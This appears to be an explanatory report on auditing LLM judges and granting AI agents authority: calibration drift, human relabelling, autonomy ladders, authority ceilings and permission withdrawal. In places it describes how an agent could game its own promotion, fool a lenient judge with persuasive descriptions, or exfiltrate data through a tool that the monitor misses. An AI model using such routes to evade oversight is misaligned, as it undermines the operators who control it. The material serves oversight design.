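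If an auditor can choose which confidence levels to examine, the floor drops to roughly the square root of ε / m. For a 1% error rate and 10,000 labels, that is 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.0. Human checks also need not be spread evenly across runs, as long as the operator records how likely each run was to be chosen.

Wang also proves that a method that uses no true labels can be badly wrong about calibration in the worst case, however many other models it consults. A second judge may still be useful in practice, but an operator needs human labels or another source of correct answers to find out whether it is.

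### When does a check expire?

The appendix of *The Verification Tax* gives a simple rule for how long a successful audit remains valid:

half-life = tolerance / drift rate

Wang's medical example allows calibration error to change by 0.02 and assumes it drifts by 0.01 per month, so an audit stays valid for two months. The paper gives six months for content moderation, 15 days for autonomous driving and 17 hours for financial trading. All of these figures rest on assumed drift rates, for which the paper cites no measurements, so only the method is worth reusing. Keeping the medical audit valid would take about 3,100 labels a month under the paper's other assumptions.

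An operator can put a measured rate of drift into the formula. If the refund judge's specificity fell steadily from 90% to 70% over three months, and the operator tolerates a change of five points, each measurement stays valid for about three weeks, so measuring once a quarter would be far too infrequent.

The rule works for gradual drift, such as customers slowly changing what they ask for. It does not help with a sudden change, such as a vendor replacing the judge, because the old measurement can be out of date the next day. Operators therefore need regular checks for gradual drift, and an immediate check whenever they learn of a sudden change or their anchor set raises an alarm.

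### Weekly relabelling at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, an August 2026 paper from Netflix, describes a system used during experiments with short messages that tell viewers why they might like a title. LLM judges assessed hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. If a judge rejected a message, the generator revised it up to three times, and the system dropped messages that still failed.

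The 300 or so messages that people relabelled each week came from three groups: those accepted at once, those accepted after revision, and those dropped. Including the dropped ones matters, because a sample of accepted work alone can't reveal false rejections. The majority of a message's three or more raters decided its label. Netflix then calculated how well the judge and each rater agreed with the majority, on three measures: the share of bad messages rejected, the share of good messages accepted, and the share of bad messages rejected for the right reason. On each measure, the judge had to satisfy:

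judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

If three raters catch 95%, 94% and 93% of the bad messages, the judge must catch at least 92%. If they catch 95%, 90% and 79%, the minimum falls to about 72%. Netflix wants this flexibility because people also disagree more when the messages are hard to judge. But one careless rater can also lower the minimum, so an operator who copies the rule should probably add a fixed minimum. The rule also slightly favors the raters, since each of them helps decide the majority label and the judge doesn't.

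When a judge falls below the threshold, software revises its rubric using the enlarged set of labelled examples. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the previous one in case it needs to revert. The paper acknowledges that Netflix has tested this process only offline, because the judges never fell below the threshold during the trial.

The weekly sample is better for noticing a decline than for ruling out rare faults. Even if the verifier had accepted all 300 messages and none had been bad, the bound on the rate of bad messages among those it accepts would be 1%, or 2,000 in a week with 200,000 accepted messages.

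### When the reviewers are wrong or change their minds

All of these methods treat human labels as correct, and small errors in the labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5% of runs at random. Then 35 of the refund agent's 700 good runs are labeled "bad", along with 285 of its 300 bad runs. The original judge correctly accepts nearly all of the 35, but each acceptance is counted as an error, so its measured specificity is 81% instead of 90%.

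The effect is much stronger when bad runs are rare. If only 5% of runs are bad, half of the runs that reviewers label bad are good, and the same judge's measured specificity drops to about 48%. An operator might replace a good judge because of the reviewers' mistakes.

Having three people label each run would bring the majority's error rate below 1% if their errors were independent. But this triples the labelling cost and, like repeated votes from a judge, doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, for instance because the guidelines are unclear. Sending a second person only the disagreements between judge and reviewer is cheaper, but it overstates the judge's accuracy because nobody rechecks the runs where both were wrong. The second reviewer should therefore also see some of the runs on which the judge and the first reviewer agreed.

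Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the judge's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. Labels collected this way make the judge look more accurate than it is.

A team can monitor its reviewers much as it monitors a judge, by mixing some old runs into each batch and comparing the new labels with the old. The repeated runs should be ones the reviewers are unlikely to remember. Reviewers also need to label some of the same runs as each other. Otherwise, when a stricter reviewer joins, as happened at micro1, the difference in labels can look like a change in the agent or the judge.

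Sometimes the labels change for a good reason, because people have learned more about what they want. The Netflix reviewers kept noticing problems that barely affected the agreement figures. Some messages met every requirement but were confusing, and some compared two stand-up comedy shows that shared tags but came from very different cultures. When such a pattern recurred, Netflix's writers retuned the judges and revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judges' rubrics follow.

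After a revision like this, a judge that has adapted to the new guidelines will seem to have got worse if the team compares it with the old labels. To avoid this, the team can relabel a sample of old runs under the new guidelines. The share of labels that change shows how much the standard has changed, and rescoring the same runs with the judge shows whether the judge has changed too.

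## Should good scores earn an agent more authority?

Suppose human checks confirm that the refund agent succeeds in 95% of its runs, and its operator is considering letting it issue refunds without approval. The score alone isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't measure how much harm the other 5% could do or how the agent would behave if a customer tried to deceive it.

### Capability, permission and justified authority

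An agent's capability is what it can do, and its permission is what its operator allows it to do. Its justified authority is what current evidence supports allowing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats authority as able to shrink or grow with that evidence. In the opening example, the refund agent received more permission than the evidence justified because the judge had weakened.

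The same agent can work with very different amounts of supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for an agent's user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who mostly watches. The paper treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil makes this decision. It rates capability and permission on separate five-level scales, and it runs two of its systems one level below what they could do:

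- One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out the whole job alone, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions, because a badly run repair could corrupt other systems that use the data.
- The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but it only gives advice. Its conclusions have no outside record to check them against, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

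The company can raise or lower either permission without reassessing capability. Zheng and colleagues explain these decisions but don't measure whether they prevented any accidents.

Human approval doesn't reduce the harm an action causes if it turns out to be a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

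### The case for earned autonomy

Under earned autonomy, an agent starts with little permission and gains more as its record grows. This is a compromise between approving every action, which takes a great deal of human attention, and granting full permission on the first day, when the operator has no evidence to go on. People can catch the agent's early mistakes while the evidence accumulates.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends spending caps and compulsory oversight for agents with little reputation, and minimal intervention for those with a good one. It also notes that an agent could build up a reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. For this reason most proposals require separate evidence for each kind of work. *Soei* (2026) proposes a ladder for coding agents, in which an agent can be at different levels for different task classes:

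| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | Apply every change |
| 1 | Edit files | Approve each step |
| 2 | Edit without approval of each step | Review claims that are unverified or contested |
| 3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | Check samples |
| 4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Set the policy and review audits |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for scientific computing, still gives its agent limited authority. The agent can edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but a person must approve every workflow it submits. Its developers would let it resubmit repaired workflows unattended only after seeing evidence that it does so reliably without human correction.

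Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an explicit rule for moving up, based on how often people have to correct the agent:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / outputs in the period

For each skill, the agent's correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three periods earlier. If the operator has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, while demotion is automatic. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate couldn't fall.

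Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, which is a more serious problem. They recommend occasionally planting known mistakes to check for this. If a reviewer approves eight of ten refunds that the operator deliberately made wrong, the low correction rate is worthless as evidence. Their pilot was small, used a language model as the judge, and didn't test the promotion rule.

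### One rung and one kind of action at a time

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets stricter conditions. An agent gains authority one level at a time, separately for each kind of action, and evidence from one kind never counts toward another. Someone can usually reverse a bad service restart by restarting again, but a mistake in replacing passwords and access keys can lock out the people who would need to fix it. A long record of successful restarts therefore doesn't justify letting the agent replace keys.

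Jarmak wants teams to record what reviewers changed, what happened afterwards, and which proposals they rejected or left to expire, because approvals alone can hide an agent's mistakes. A reviewer might approve every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting which customer it refers to. The approval rate would be 100%, yet the agent would have made a serious mistake every time if it had worked alone.

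Jarmak cites a practitioner article that suggests promoting an agent once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but points out that no measurement supports that figure. A percentage also means little without the number of cases behind it. Approving 9 of 10 proposals unchanged is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, while approving 90 of 100 narrows the range to 83% to 94%.

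A team may never collect enough cases to bound the rate of rare but serious failures. An agent that replaces access keys ten times a month would need 25 years to reach the 3,000 failure-free attempts required to bound its failure rate at 0.1%. Jarmak concludes that an agent can't earn wider autonomy for such an action from its local record, even if that record is perfect.

Reviewers must also understand what they approve. Before being shown the answers, they should be able to predict what an action will affect, find out how to reverse it, and locate the evidence for the agent's claims. Jarmak bases this test on a controlled study by Chen and colleagues, in which people who had a limited understanding of an agent were reluctant to give it more autonomy even as it became more capable. That study concerns willingness to adopt automation, so it doesn't show that the test would prevent bad approvals,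 though it seems likely to.

Actions that are irreversible or have very wide effects should always need human approval, however good the agent's record. Jarmak thinks most teams should currently keep most consequential actions below full autonomy, because the evidence is thin and applies only to particular actions. As Jarmak says, the evidence for the ladder itself is also thin. It consists of the practitioner article and the study by Chen and colleagues.

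### A ceiling that no score can raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, object to letting good performance raise the outer limit on what an agent may do, though they don't object to gradual promotion. Competence on ordinary tasks is no evidence that the agent will resist a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message. The agent also produces much of the evidence about its performance, so it has some control over its own promotion.

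In their model, the user fixes an authority ceiling, B, when granting permission. The ceiling is the full set of effects that the agent may ever have under that grant. Software can propose more or less authority as the work proceeds, but the agent receives only the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means "what the two have in common". Suppose the ceiling allows refunds of up to $100, and a good score leads the software to propose refunds of up to $500 and changes to customers' addresses. The agent can then issue refunds of up to $100 but can't change addresses. Reductions in authority take effect freely, while increases need whatever evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

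The grant also specifies a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change after which the permission remains valid. It might include updates to the product catalogue but not a switch to another company's model. If a change falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is only a $5 refund.

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch for: changes in the agent's model, instructions or memory; its tools; the agents it delegates to; the phase of the task; the outside content that influences the agent; and the controls that restrain it. A change of phase is easy to miss because a coding agent may keep the same model and tools when it moves from testing software to publishing it. The controls include verifiers, so replacing one could itself suspend the grant of authority.

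### Why the ceiling holds

The ceiling is useful only if the agent can't get past it. Zhang and Zhang prove that it can't, whatever changes the agent undergoes, under four assumptions:

- Every protected effect, such as paying out money, passes through a monitor that can block it.
- The request that the monitor checks covers everything the action will really do.
- All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling set by the user.
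- The agent can't alter the monitor.

The monitor lets an action through only if the request fits within the agent's active authority. This gives a chain in which ⊆ means "lies within":

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

If a refund pays out $60, the request must have shown at least $60, and the monitor can't have approved a request above $100. The same reasoning applies to every protected effect, since they all pass through the monitor.

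The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, which can fail in practice. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that may run tests on its own machine but may not use the network. Someone adds a network tool, but the monitor doesn't register the change. When the agent uses the tool to send its test output to a remote server, the monitor classifies the request as a local test and approves it.

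Jarmak found that the first assumption failed in a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions for human approval. Some scripts kept running when a component was missing, so actions could go ahead without approval. An operator who relies on a ceiling therefore needs to test it by removing components and rejecting requests, preferably where a failure can't do real damage.

### What counts as independent evidence?

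An operator might limit the agent to $50 until it has proved itself, but this guarantees no more than the ceiling does against an attacker who controls the agent. The attacker can produce any proof the agent can, for example by having it handle small refunds perfectly until the limit rises to $100.

Test results and error rates are still useful below the ceiling because they help predict ordinary mistakes, but they can't support a guarantee about the worst case.

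Having another company run a judge doesn't make it independent in the required sense, because its verdict still depends on what the agent does and writes. The agent may be able to earn a good verdict by describing bad work persuasively, and an agent trained against the judge may have learned to do so. Zhang and Zhang ask whether the agent could bring about the evidence using the authority it already has. It normally couldn't bring about a manager's signature, an outside audit, an evaluation it has no power to run on itself, or the end of a fixed waiting period. The certificates of agent behaviour that Feng and colleagues propose, which an outside body would issue, might also qualify.

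A manager's signature adds little if the manager has read only the agent's summary. Checking the refund against the order and the bank record would be better, provided the agent can't edit either. The tighter guarantee also lasts only until the evidence arrives, because once the manager has signed, the agent can use the extra authority well or badly.

### The refund agent with a lenient judge

Suppose a person must approve the refund agent's refunds at first. Each time it scores at least 75% at a review, it is promoted, first to issuing refunds of up to $100 on its own, then to refunds of up to $1,000. The company pays every refund that the judge passes. The agent's true score is 70%, but its weakened judge gives it 75.5%, so it gets both promotions.

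In 1,000 runs, the weakened judge passes 90 bad ones. The table shows the most the company could lose at the top of the ladder, with and without a $100 ceiling.

| | No separate ceiling | $100 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest refund without approval | $1,000 | $100 |
| Loss if the judge passes 90 bad refunds | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Loss if all 1,000 refunds are bad and the judge passes them | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

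The last row gives the guarantee against an attacker. If the agent can earn its own promotions, the million-dollar figure applies even while the agent is on a lower rung, because Zhang and Zhang's analysis can't rule out that the agent will reach the top.

Jarmak's ladder would probably not have promoted this agent. While people still had to approve every refund, they should have rejected or corrected about 300 in 1,000, which would have shown that the judge's score was too high. But if the reviewers had followed the judge's verdicts, they would have repeated its mistakes, and the agent would have moved up.

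The ceiling doesn't depend on the reviewers or the judge, but it still allows considerable harm, because the agent could repeatedly pay $100 to the wrong person. Zhang and Zhang's fuller model therefore also limits the number of protected actions under a grant. A limit of 200 refunds would reduce the worst-case loss from refunds to $20,000. Their theorem doesn't cover the flow of information. An agent that may read customers' files and send messages could disclose someone's address without exceeding either permission. It could also promise a $500 credit in a message if the ceiling restricts payments but not promises.

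### Where should the ceiling be?

The ceiling must be high enough for the agent to be useful but low enough to limit losses. If most refunds are between $40 and $80, a $20 ceiling sends most of them to a person. A $5,000 ceiling lets them all through but allows losses of up to $5 million over 1,000 refunds. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this problem but offer no general method for choosing a ceiling. They also have no experimental data, so nobody knows how often their system would interrupt harmless work.

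The objection is fair, but it also applies to a ladder, since somebody has to decide what its top rung allows. An operator can at least start from the loss it could bear. If the agent makes 100 refunds a day, people check the payments every evening, and the company could absorb a loss of $10,000, the ceiling should be no more than $100 per refund. The ceiling can be higher for actions that are easy to reverse.

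The harder problem is that the operator can always issue a new grant with a higher ceiling, and nothing in the model prevents them from doing so because the score has gone up. If a finance manager raises the limit every quarter based on the same lenient judge's results, the agent's authority can again grow without a fixed limit, even though a person approves each increase. The manager should instead look at evidence from outside the judge, such as disputed payments and a sample of refunds that people have checked themselves, and reconsider how much the company can afford to lose.

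## How should verifier drift and coverage gaps change what an agent may do?

An authority ceiling limits how much damage a faulty judge can do, but the operator must still decide what the agent may do below it. A permission that depends on a verifier should shrink when the evidence about that verifier gets worse or goes out of date. The operator therefore needs to know which evidence each permission depends on, which a single success rate doesn't show.

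### A record for each kind of work

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that does three kinds of work. It updates dependencies, which are the outside software packages that the company's programs use. It also fixes bugs and writes database migrations, which are scripts that change how a database is organised. The company lets the agent put changes into use unattended if it can be 95% confident that at most 2% of the changes its verifier accepts are bad. Its record might look like this:

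| | Dependency updates | Bug fixes | Database migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Tests, judge A with prompt 4 | Tests, judge A with prompt 7 | None |
| Last audit | 1 September | 1 September | None |
| Human checks of accepted changes | 300, all good | 60, all good | None |
| Upper bound on bad changes among those accepted | 1% | 5% | Unknown |
| Requirement coverage | 5 of 5 | 4 of 6 | None |
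| Share of runs judged | 100% | 100% | None |
| Permission | Unattended | A person approves each change | Proposals only |

The bounds come from the 3/n rule. A bound of 2% requires about 150 clean checks, so bug fixes need about 90 more. For migrations, the agent only writes the script, and a person decides whether to run it.

A weakness in any one row can limit the permission. For example, an operator can estimate a success rate by judging 10% of runs. But if the agent may deploy a change only when the judge accepts it, the judge has to examine every change.

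Requirement coverage matters even when the bound is good. If people checked the bug fixes against all six requirements, the 5% bound includes faults in the two that the verifier ignores. But if such faults became more common after the audit, the verifier's verdicts would not change. Low coverage is therefore a reason to audit more often.

The record should also include the versions of the agent and the reviewers' guidelines, because a change in either can make the bound out of date.

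### When sound evidence no longer applies

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, describes software that adjusts an agent's permissions when the evidence for them changes. A piece of evidence counts only if it passes two tests:

usable evidence = valid now and applicable to current conditions

Evidence is valid if it is genuine and in date, and applicable if the conditions it depends on still hold. Shajari's main example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test report is still valid but no longer applicable, because it doesn't show how the agent will perform in the new conditions. The agent's permissions may then need to shrink, even though the agent hasn't changed.

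A change of this kind can pass through four stages:

system or surroundings → usable evidence → supported claims → authority

It can also stop at any stage. If a second test covered turbulent markets, the claim that the agent trades safely may still have enough support, in which case the permissions stay the same. Each operator's policy specifies which claims each permission requires, so two operators with the same evidence can grant different permissions, though neither can exceed the ceiling.

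There is often a delay between approving an action and carrying it out. Shajari therefore gives the agent's current authority a version number, which increases whenever that authority changes. Suppose the software approves an order under version 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number becomes 42. The software at the exit then refuses the order because it carries the old number, and the agent has to ask again.

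The version number doesn't cover every kind of outdated approval. For example, an agent may have general permission to place orders of up to $10,000 but also need clearance from the compliance department for a particular $8,000 order. If the department withdraws its clearance, the agent's general permission stays the same, and so does the version number. Shajari proposes another number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't have it.

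Treating a replaced judge as this kind of change is an extension of the paper. Shajari's model can represent one, because its map of what depends on what can include the sources of evidence. The paper also notes that an operator may need evidence about an evaluator's own reliability. But none of its tests or worked examples replaces an evaluator. For the coding agent, the extended chain would be:

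judge A → 300 clean checks → "at most 2% of accepted updates are bad" → unattended updates

When judge B takes over, the 300 checks are still valid, but they cover updates that judge A accepted, so they no longer fully support the claim.

The paper's tests cover one domain, an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved from familiar conditions to unfamiliar ones. The agent's limit for a single order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose orders, not place them. It regained its permissions when familiar conditions returned. In another test, two operators applied different policies to the same evidence. The stricter policy ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed it with a $5,000 limit. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect on permissions. The software also stopped an order approved under an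 old version number from reaching the broker.

In the closest test to replacing a judge, Shajari replaced the trading agent's own model. The agent's authority shrank, but the paper doesn't report the new limits.

These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that it would notice a change soon enough, because Shajari supplied each change directly. Shajari designed the software and the tests and has two pending patent applications in this area, so independent tests would be valuable.

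### What happens to an action without current evidence?

When the software stops an agent's action, the right next step depends on why it stopped it. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, distinguishes denying an action from halting it. The software denies an action if it has all the facts it needs and they show that the agent may not do it, and halts the action if it can't tell whether the agent may do it.

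In Fernandez's example, a payment depends on the account's status, the transaction limit and a risk indicator. If the payment is over the limit, the software denies it. If the uncertainty about the risk indicator is 0.35 and the rules allow at most 0.2, the software halts the payment, looks for better information and tries again.

The same distinction is useful for verifiers. If an audit finds that 6% of the changes a judge accepts are bad, the company has to improve the judge. If nobody has audited the judge, the company needs to collect human labels, and the judge may turn out to be fine. If the log recorded only "not permitted" in both cases, the company couldn't tell from it which to do.

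Fernandez lists seven decision codes. The right-hand column applies them to the coding agent.

| Condition | Response | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary facts are known and the rules allow the action | Execute | The audit is current and the bound is 1% |
| A necessary fact is missing | Halt and try to recover it | Nobody recorded which judge accepted the change |
| A necessary fact is too uncertain | Halt and try to recover it | Only 60 clean checks support the bound |
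| The software lacks a signal that it needs to work out which facts matter | Halt and request the signal | The change has no task class |
| Authority held earlier, but something has changed | Halt and recalculate | Judge B has replaced judge A |
| Something changed that authority doesn't depend on | Execute and log the change | The weekly report has a new layout |
| Authority holds only in part | Reduce the scope and reconsider | The human checks covered only minor updates |

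The list has no code for an ordinary denial, although one of the worked examples ends in one. The code for partial authority, probably the most useful code in practice, doesn't fit the formal definition, in which the software either can or can't evaluate an action. Fernandez offers proofs but no experiments, and acknowledges that an action could wait forever if the missing information never arrives.

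Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, let work continue by a slower method. Their agent turns work it repeats often into scripts, each with a guard that identifies the requests the script can handle. They call these requests the script's coverage, which is different from verifier coverage. When a script loses coverage, its requests go back to the slower method, in which the model reasons through the task. A script can lose coverage because of a guard warning, a lasting difference between its results and the model's, a statistical drift alarm, or a person's decision. As in their promotion rule, nobody has to authorise a reduction in autonomy.

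Weber and Taneja's system also tests the fallback before it promotes a script. For the software company, the fallback from unattended updates is human approval, so the company should first check that it has enough reviewers. Otherwise, withdrawing permission for unattended updates could create a queue, and tired reviewers could approve whatever is in it. Weber and Taneja would monitor how long reviewers take, how often they reject something and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve changes in seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the system stops admitting new scripts unattended. Reviewers may reject little because the agent is good, so the planted mistakes that Weber and Taneja recommend elsewhere are a better test.

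One of Weber and Taneja's rules nearly covers the case where a judge is replaced. The system tests scripts by comparing them with an older version of the agent. If the company has to move that older version to a new model, they treat the move as a demotion, because the earlier comparisons no longer count.

Their results also show why an operator shouldn't rely on one automatic trigger. The guard accepted requests it should have passed on in 2.6% of cases when people reworded requests naturally, and in 26% of cases near the edge of what the script could handle. The test that compares a script's steps with those of the older version missed 11 of 13 such failures.

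### Expiry dates

_The verification.* Constraint Family_ (Krausz, 2026) proposes rules for how long a verdict remains usable. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard, and it expires in April 2027.

The draft covers factual claims that an agent relies on when it acts. Before the action, a verifier issues a signed receipt containing a decision to act or halt. Only one of the decision table's nine rows leads to action, where the evidence supports the claim, the verifier's confidence is high enough, and the claim has survived an attempt to undermine it. If the receipt is missing or unreadable, the software must halt.

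A receipt can become outdated in three ways, each with its own rule:

| What is out of date | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The signature | Halt |
| The evidence | Not use the receipt for new actions, though it may still help in reviewing old ones |
| The verifier's calibration | Check the claim again if possible, but the operator may choose to accept the receipt |

The separate rules are sensible because a news report can be out of date in a day while the verifier's error rates hold for months. But the rule on calibration seems too lenient for a permission to act unattended. The company's 2% limit depends entirely on the judge's error rates, so fixing an outdated estimate of them should be required. The record also needs a version number for sudden changes, since an expiry date deals only with gradual drift.

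The draft requires verifiers to report failures of their own equipment separately from findings about the claim. This would prevent the problem Yang and colleagues found in their debate software, which recorded an unreadable verdict as a vote for answer A. If a judge times out while checking the coding agent's change, it has neither accepted nor rejected the change. The change should wait, but the timeout shouldn't count against the agent.

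Krausz also requires the issuer to name the calibration dataset and explain the scoring so that outsiders can repeat the measurement. An operator still needs some private anchors. A signed and repeatable verdict can still be wrong. For example, one working implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a public fact-checking test.

### Replacing the judge

Suppose the company replaces judge A with judge B, and the agent stays the same. It has saved the last quarter's 1,000 dependency updates, including the 900 that judge A accepted. The 300 human checks were a random sample of those 900. Judge B now scores all 1,000, which takes no human work:

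| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepted | 850 | 50 |
| Judge A rejected | 30 | 70 |

The human labels are still correct, since changing the judge doesn't change whether an update is good. But they cover only updates that judge A accepted. About 283 of the 300 labels are for updates among the 850 that both judges accept. The other 17 are for good updates that judge B rejects, so they help measure its false rejections. The 30 updates that only judge B accepts have no human labels.

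The 300 labelled updates can't show whether judge B accepts bad updates, because all 300 are good. Judge B would make no false acceptances on this set even if it accepted every update it was given.

The 283 clean checks limit the share of bad updates in the group of 850 to about 1.1%, or nine updates. If x of the 30 newly accepted updates are bad, the bound for judge B is:

share of bad updates among those accepted ≤ (9 + x) / 880

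If all 30 are bad, the bound is 4.4%, which is over the company's limit. The agent therefore loses permission to deploy updates unattended, and a person has to approve each one. People then check the 30. If at most eight are bad, the bound is no higher than 1.9% and the agent can regain permission. This takes 30 new checks, compared with about 150 if the company had thrown away the old labels.

The calculation assumes that the agent will keep producing the same kind of work and that the reviewers' standards haven't changed. It also assumes that judge B is fairly consistent, since the table has only one verdict for each update.

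If judge A is still available, the permission doesn't have to lapse completely. While people check the 30, the agent can keep deploying updates that both judges accept, because the old labels already support a bound of 1.1% for those. Both judges accept 85% of all updates in the saved data. This is a practical use of Fernandez's code for partial authority, but the company has to plan the replacement in advance, because if a vendor replaces judge A without warning, only its saved verdicts remain.

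A person already has to approve each bug fix, so permission for bug fixes doesn't depend on the judge and doesn't lapse. The labels are also easier to reuse because reviewers have examined all 80 bug fixes so far, including the 20 that judge A rejected. Suppose judge B accepts 66 of the 80, of which reviewers labeled 64 good and two bad. The upper bound on the rate of bad fixes rises from 5% to about 9%. With two bad fixes in the sample, the company would need about 315 checks in total to reach 2%, even if the new checks found no more bad fixes.

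Judge B is therefore acceptable for dependency updates if the 30 turn out well, but it looks worse than judge A for bug fixes. The company could keep judge A for bug fixes, or change judge B's prompt to catch the two bad fixes and then test the new prompt on others. The company also has to decide separately for each kind of work whether to recalibrate, rescore or withhold a judge.

Database migrations are unaffected, because no permission for them depended on judge A. If judge B's developers say that it can assess migrations too, their claim justifies testing judge B on migrations, but not letting the agent run them.

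Some dependency updates may already be queued when the company changes judges. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent's authority has shrunk, so its version number increases and the software refuses all the queued updates. Whether this is right depends on why the company replaced judge A. If it switched only because judge B is cheaper, judge A's verdicts are as reliable as before, and the 1% bound still covers the updates it accepted. If somebody discovered a fault in judge A, the updates should stop.

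The scheme would also stop bug fixes that people had already approved, because Shajari's prototype has one version number for all of an agent's permissions. A change to one permission cancels pending actions under all of them. Shajari mentions separate version numbers for separate tasks as a possible extension, and an operator with several task classes would probably need them.

### Withdrawing too often or too late

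The company also needs a rule for withdrawing a permission when the judge hasn't changed but people start to find bad updates. The obvious rule is to withdraw the permission whenever the bound rises above 2%. With 300 checks, two bad updates are enough to trigger this, since they raise the bound to 2.1%.

This rule would often withdraw the permission needlessly. Even if only 0.5% of accepted updates are bad, a quarter of the rate the company tolerates, an audit of 300 updates will find two or more bad ones 44% of the time. The table compares this rule with two less strict ones. Each figure is the chance that such an audit leads to a withdrawal.

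| Withdraw if people find | 0.5% are bad | 2% are bad | 4% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 bad updates | 44% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 7 bad updates | Under 1% | 39% | 96% |
| At least 11 bad updates | Under 1% | 4% | 66% |

Under the last rule, the company withdraws the permission only when it is about 95% confident that the true rate is above 2%. This rule would miss a third of cases in which the rate is twice the limit. The middle rule, under which the company withdraws the permission when over 2% of the sample is bad, seems the best of the three for dependency updates. The company can still require a bound of 2% before it grants the permission. A stricter rule for granting than for withdrawing also stops the permission from switching on and off after every audit, a problem that both Fernandez and Shajari mention.

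The company's response should depend on how severe the mistakes are, as well as how many there are. If one update sends customers' data to a stranger, the company should stop the agent at once, whatever the other 299 checks found. For work where such mistakes are likely, the strictest rule may be worth the false alarms it causes.

The middle rule is suitable only while the judge and the agent stay the same. After a replacement, the company has too little evidence, so it has to compare the cost of human approval with the harm the new judge might let through.

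Judge B would accept about 68 updates a week. If the permission were withdrawn, people would have to approve each one, which at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours a week. In the worst case, where 4.4% are bad, keeping the permission would let through about three bad updates a week. If each takes four hours to repair, that adds up to about 12 hours, so withdrawing the permission saves almost no time even in the worst case. If each takes 40 hours, withdrawal is worthwhile as long as the worst case has at least a one-in-ten chance of being true.

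In this example, the company can avoid most of the dilemma. Checking the 30 newly accepted updates takes about five hours, so the permission needs to lapse for only a day or so. A short withdrawal to answer a specific question is much less disruptive than one that lasts until somebody feels confident again.

Stopping can also cause harm, so Fernandez's claim that in safety-critical systems it is always better to halt than to act without established authority is too strong. Many dependency updates close security holes, and an attacker may exploit a hole while the update waits for approval. The company should therefore move urgent security updates to the front of the queue.

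An attacker may even try to cause withdrawals. To keep a security hole open, they could report false problems with the agent's updates until the company stops deploying them. Shajari suggests asking for confirmation of uncertain reports but responding immediately to a clear failure, such as an invalid cryptographic signature. The paper doesn't test how well this works.

Late withdrawals are hardest to avoid when nobody knows that anything has changed. As Shajari acknowledges, a version number can't increase until somebody notices the change. By the earlier estimate, detecting a small increase in a judge's leniency takes about 270 anchor readings. If the company takes one reading for every ten updates, that requires 2,700 updates, or about eight months of work for this agent. If it takes 30 readings every night, it needs nine days. A team with little work to judge should therefore take anchor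 readings on a fixed schedule rather than by number of updates.

### Restoring access when coverage improves

An operator can also restore an agent's authority when it starts checking something it couldn't check before. In July 2026, OpenAI described restoring limited access to a model built for long tasks once it was monitoring the model's sequences of actions. This is OpenAI's account of its own decision, so it illustrates the approach but isn't independent evidence that the monitoring was good enough.

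Monitoring sequences of actions closes a gap in coverage, because each action can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not. The refund agent from earlier could pay the same customer $100 five times, and a verifier that examined one payment at a time would pass all five. Limited access is a reasonable start because an operator can't know how many bad sequences a new monitor misses until people have checked some of its verdicts.

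The coding company could improve its coverage of database migrations in a similar way. A verifier could run each migration on a copy of the database, check that no records have disappeared, and check that the company's programs still work. It could then reverse the migration and compare the result with the original. Before relying on this verifier, the company should test it on several good migrations and on some with planted faults.

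Even then, the agent might not earn permission to run migrations unattended. If it writes ten a month, 150 clean checks would take 15 months, and either the agent or the verifier would probably change in that time. Some migrations also delete data that nobody can recover, and Jarmak would require human approval for those however good the record is. The verifier would still be useful, because the person approving a migration could first see what it did to the copy.
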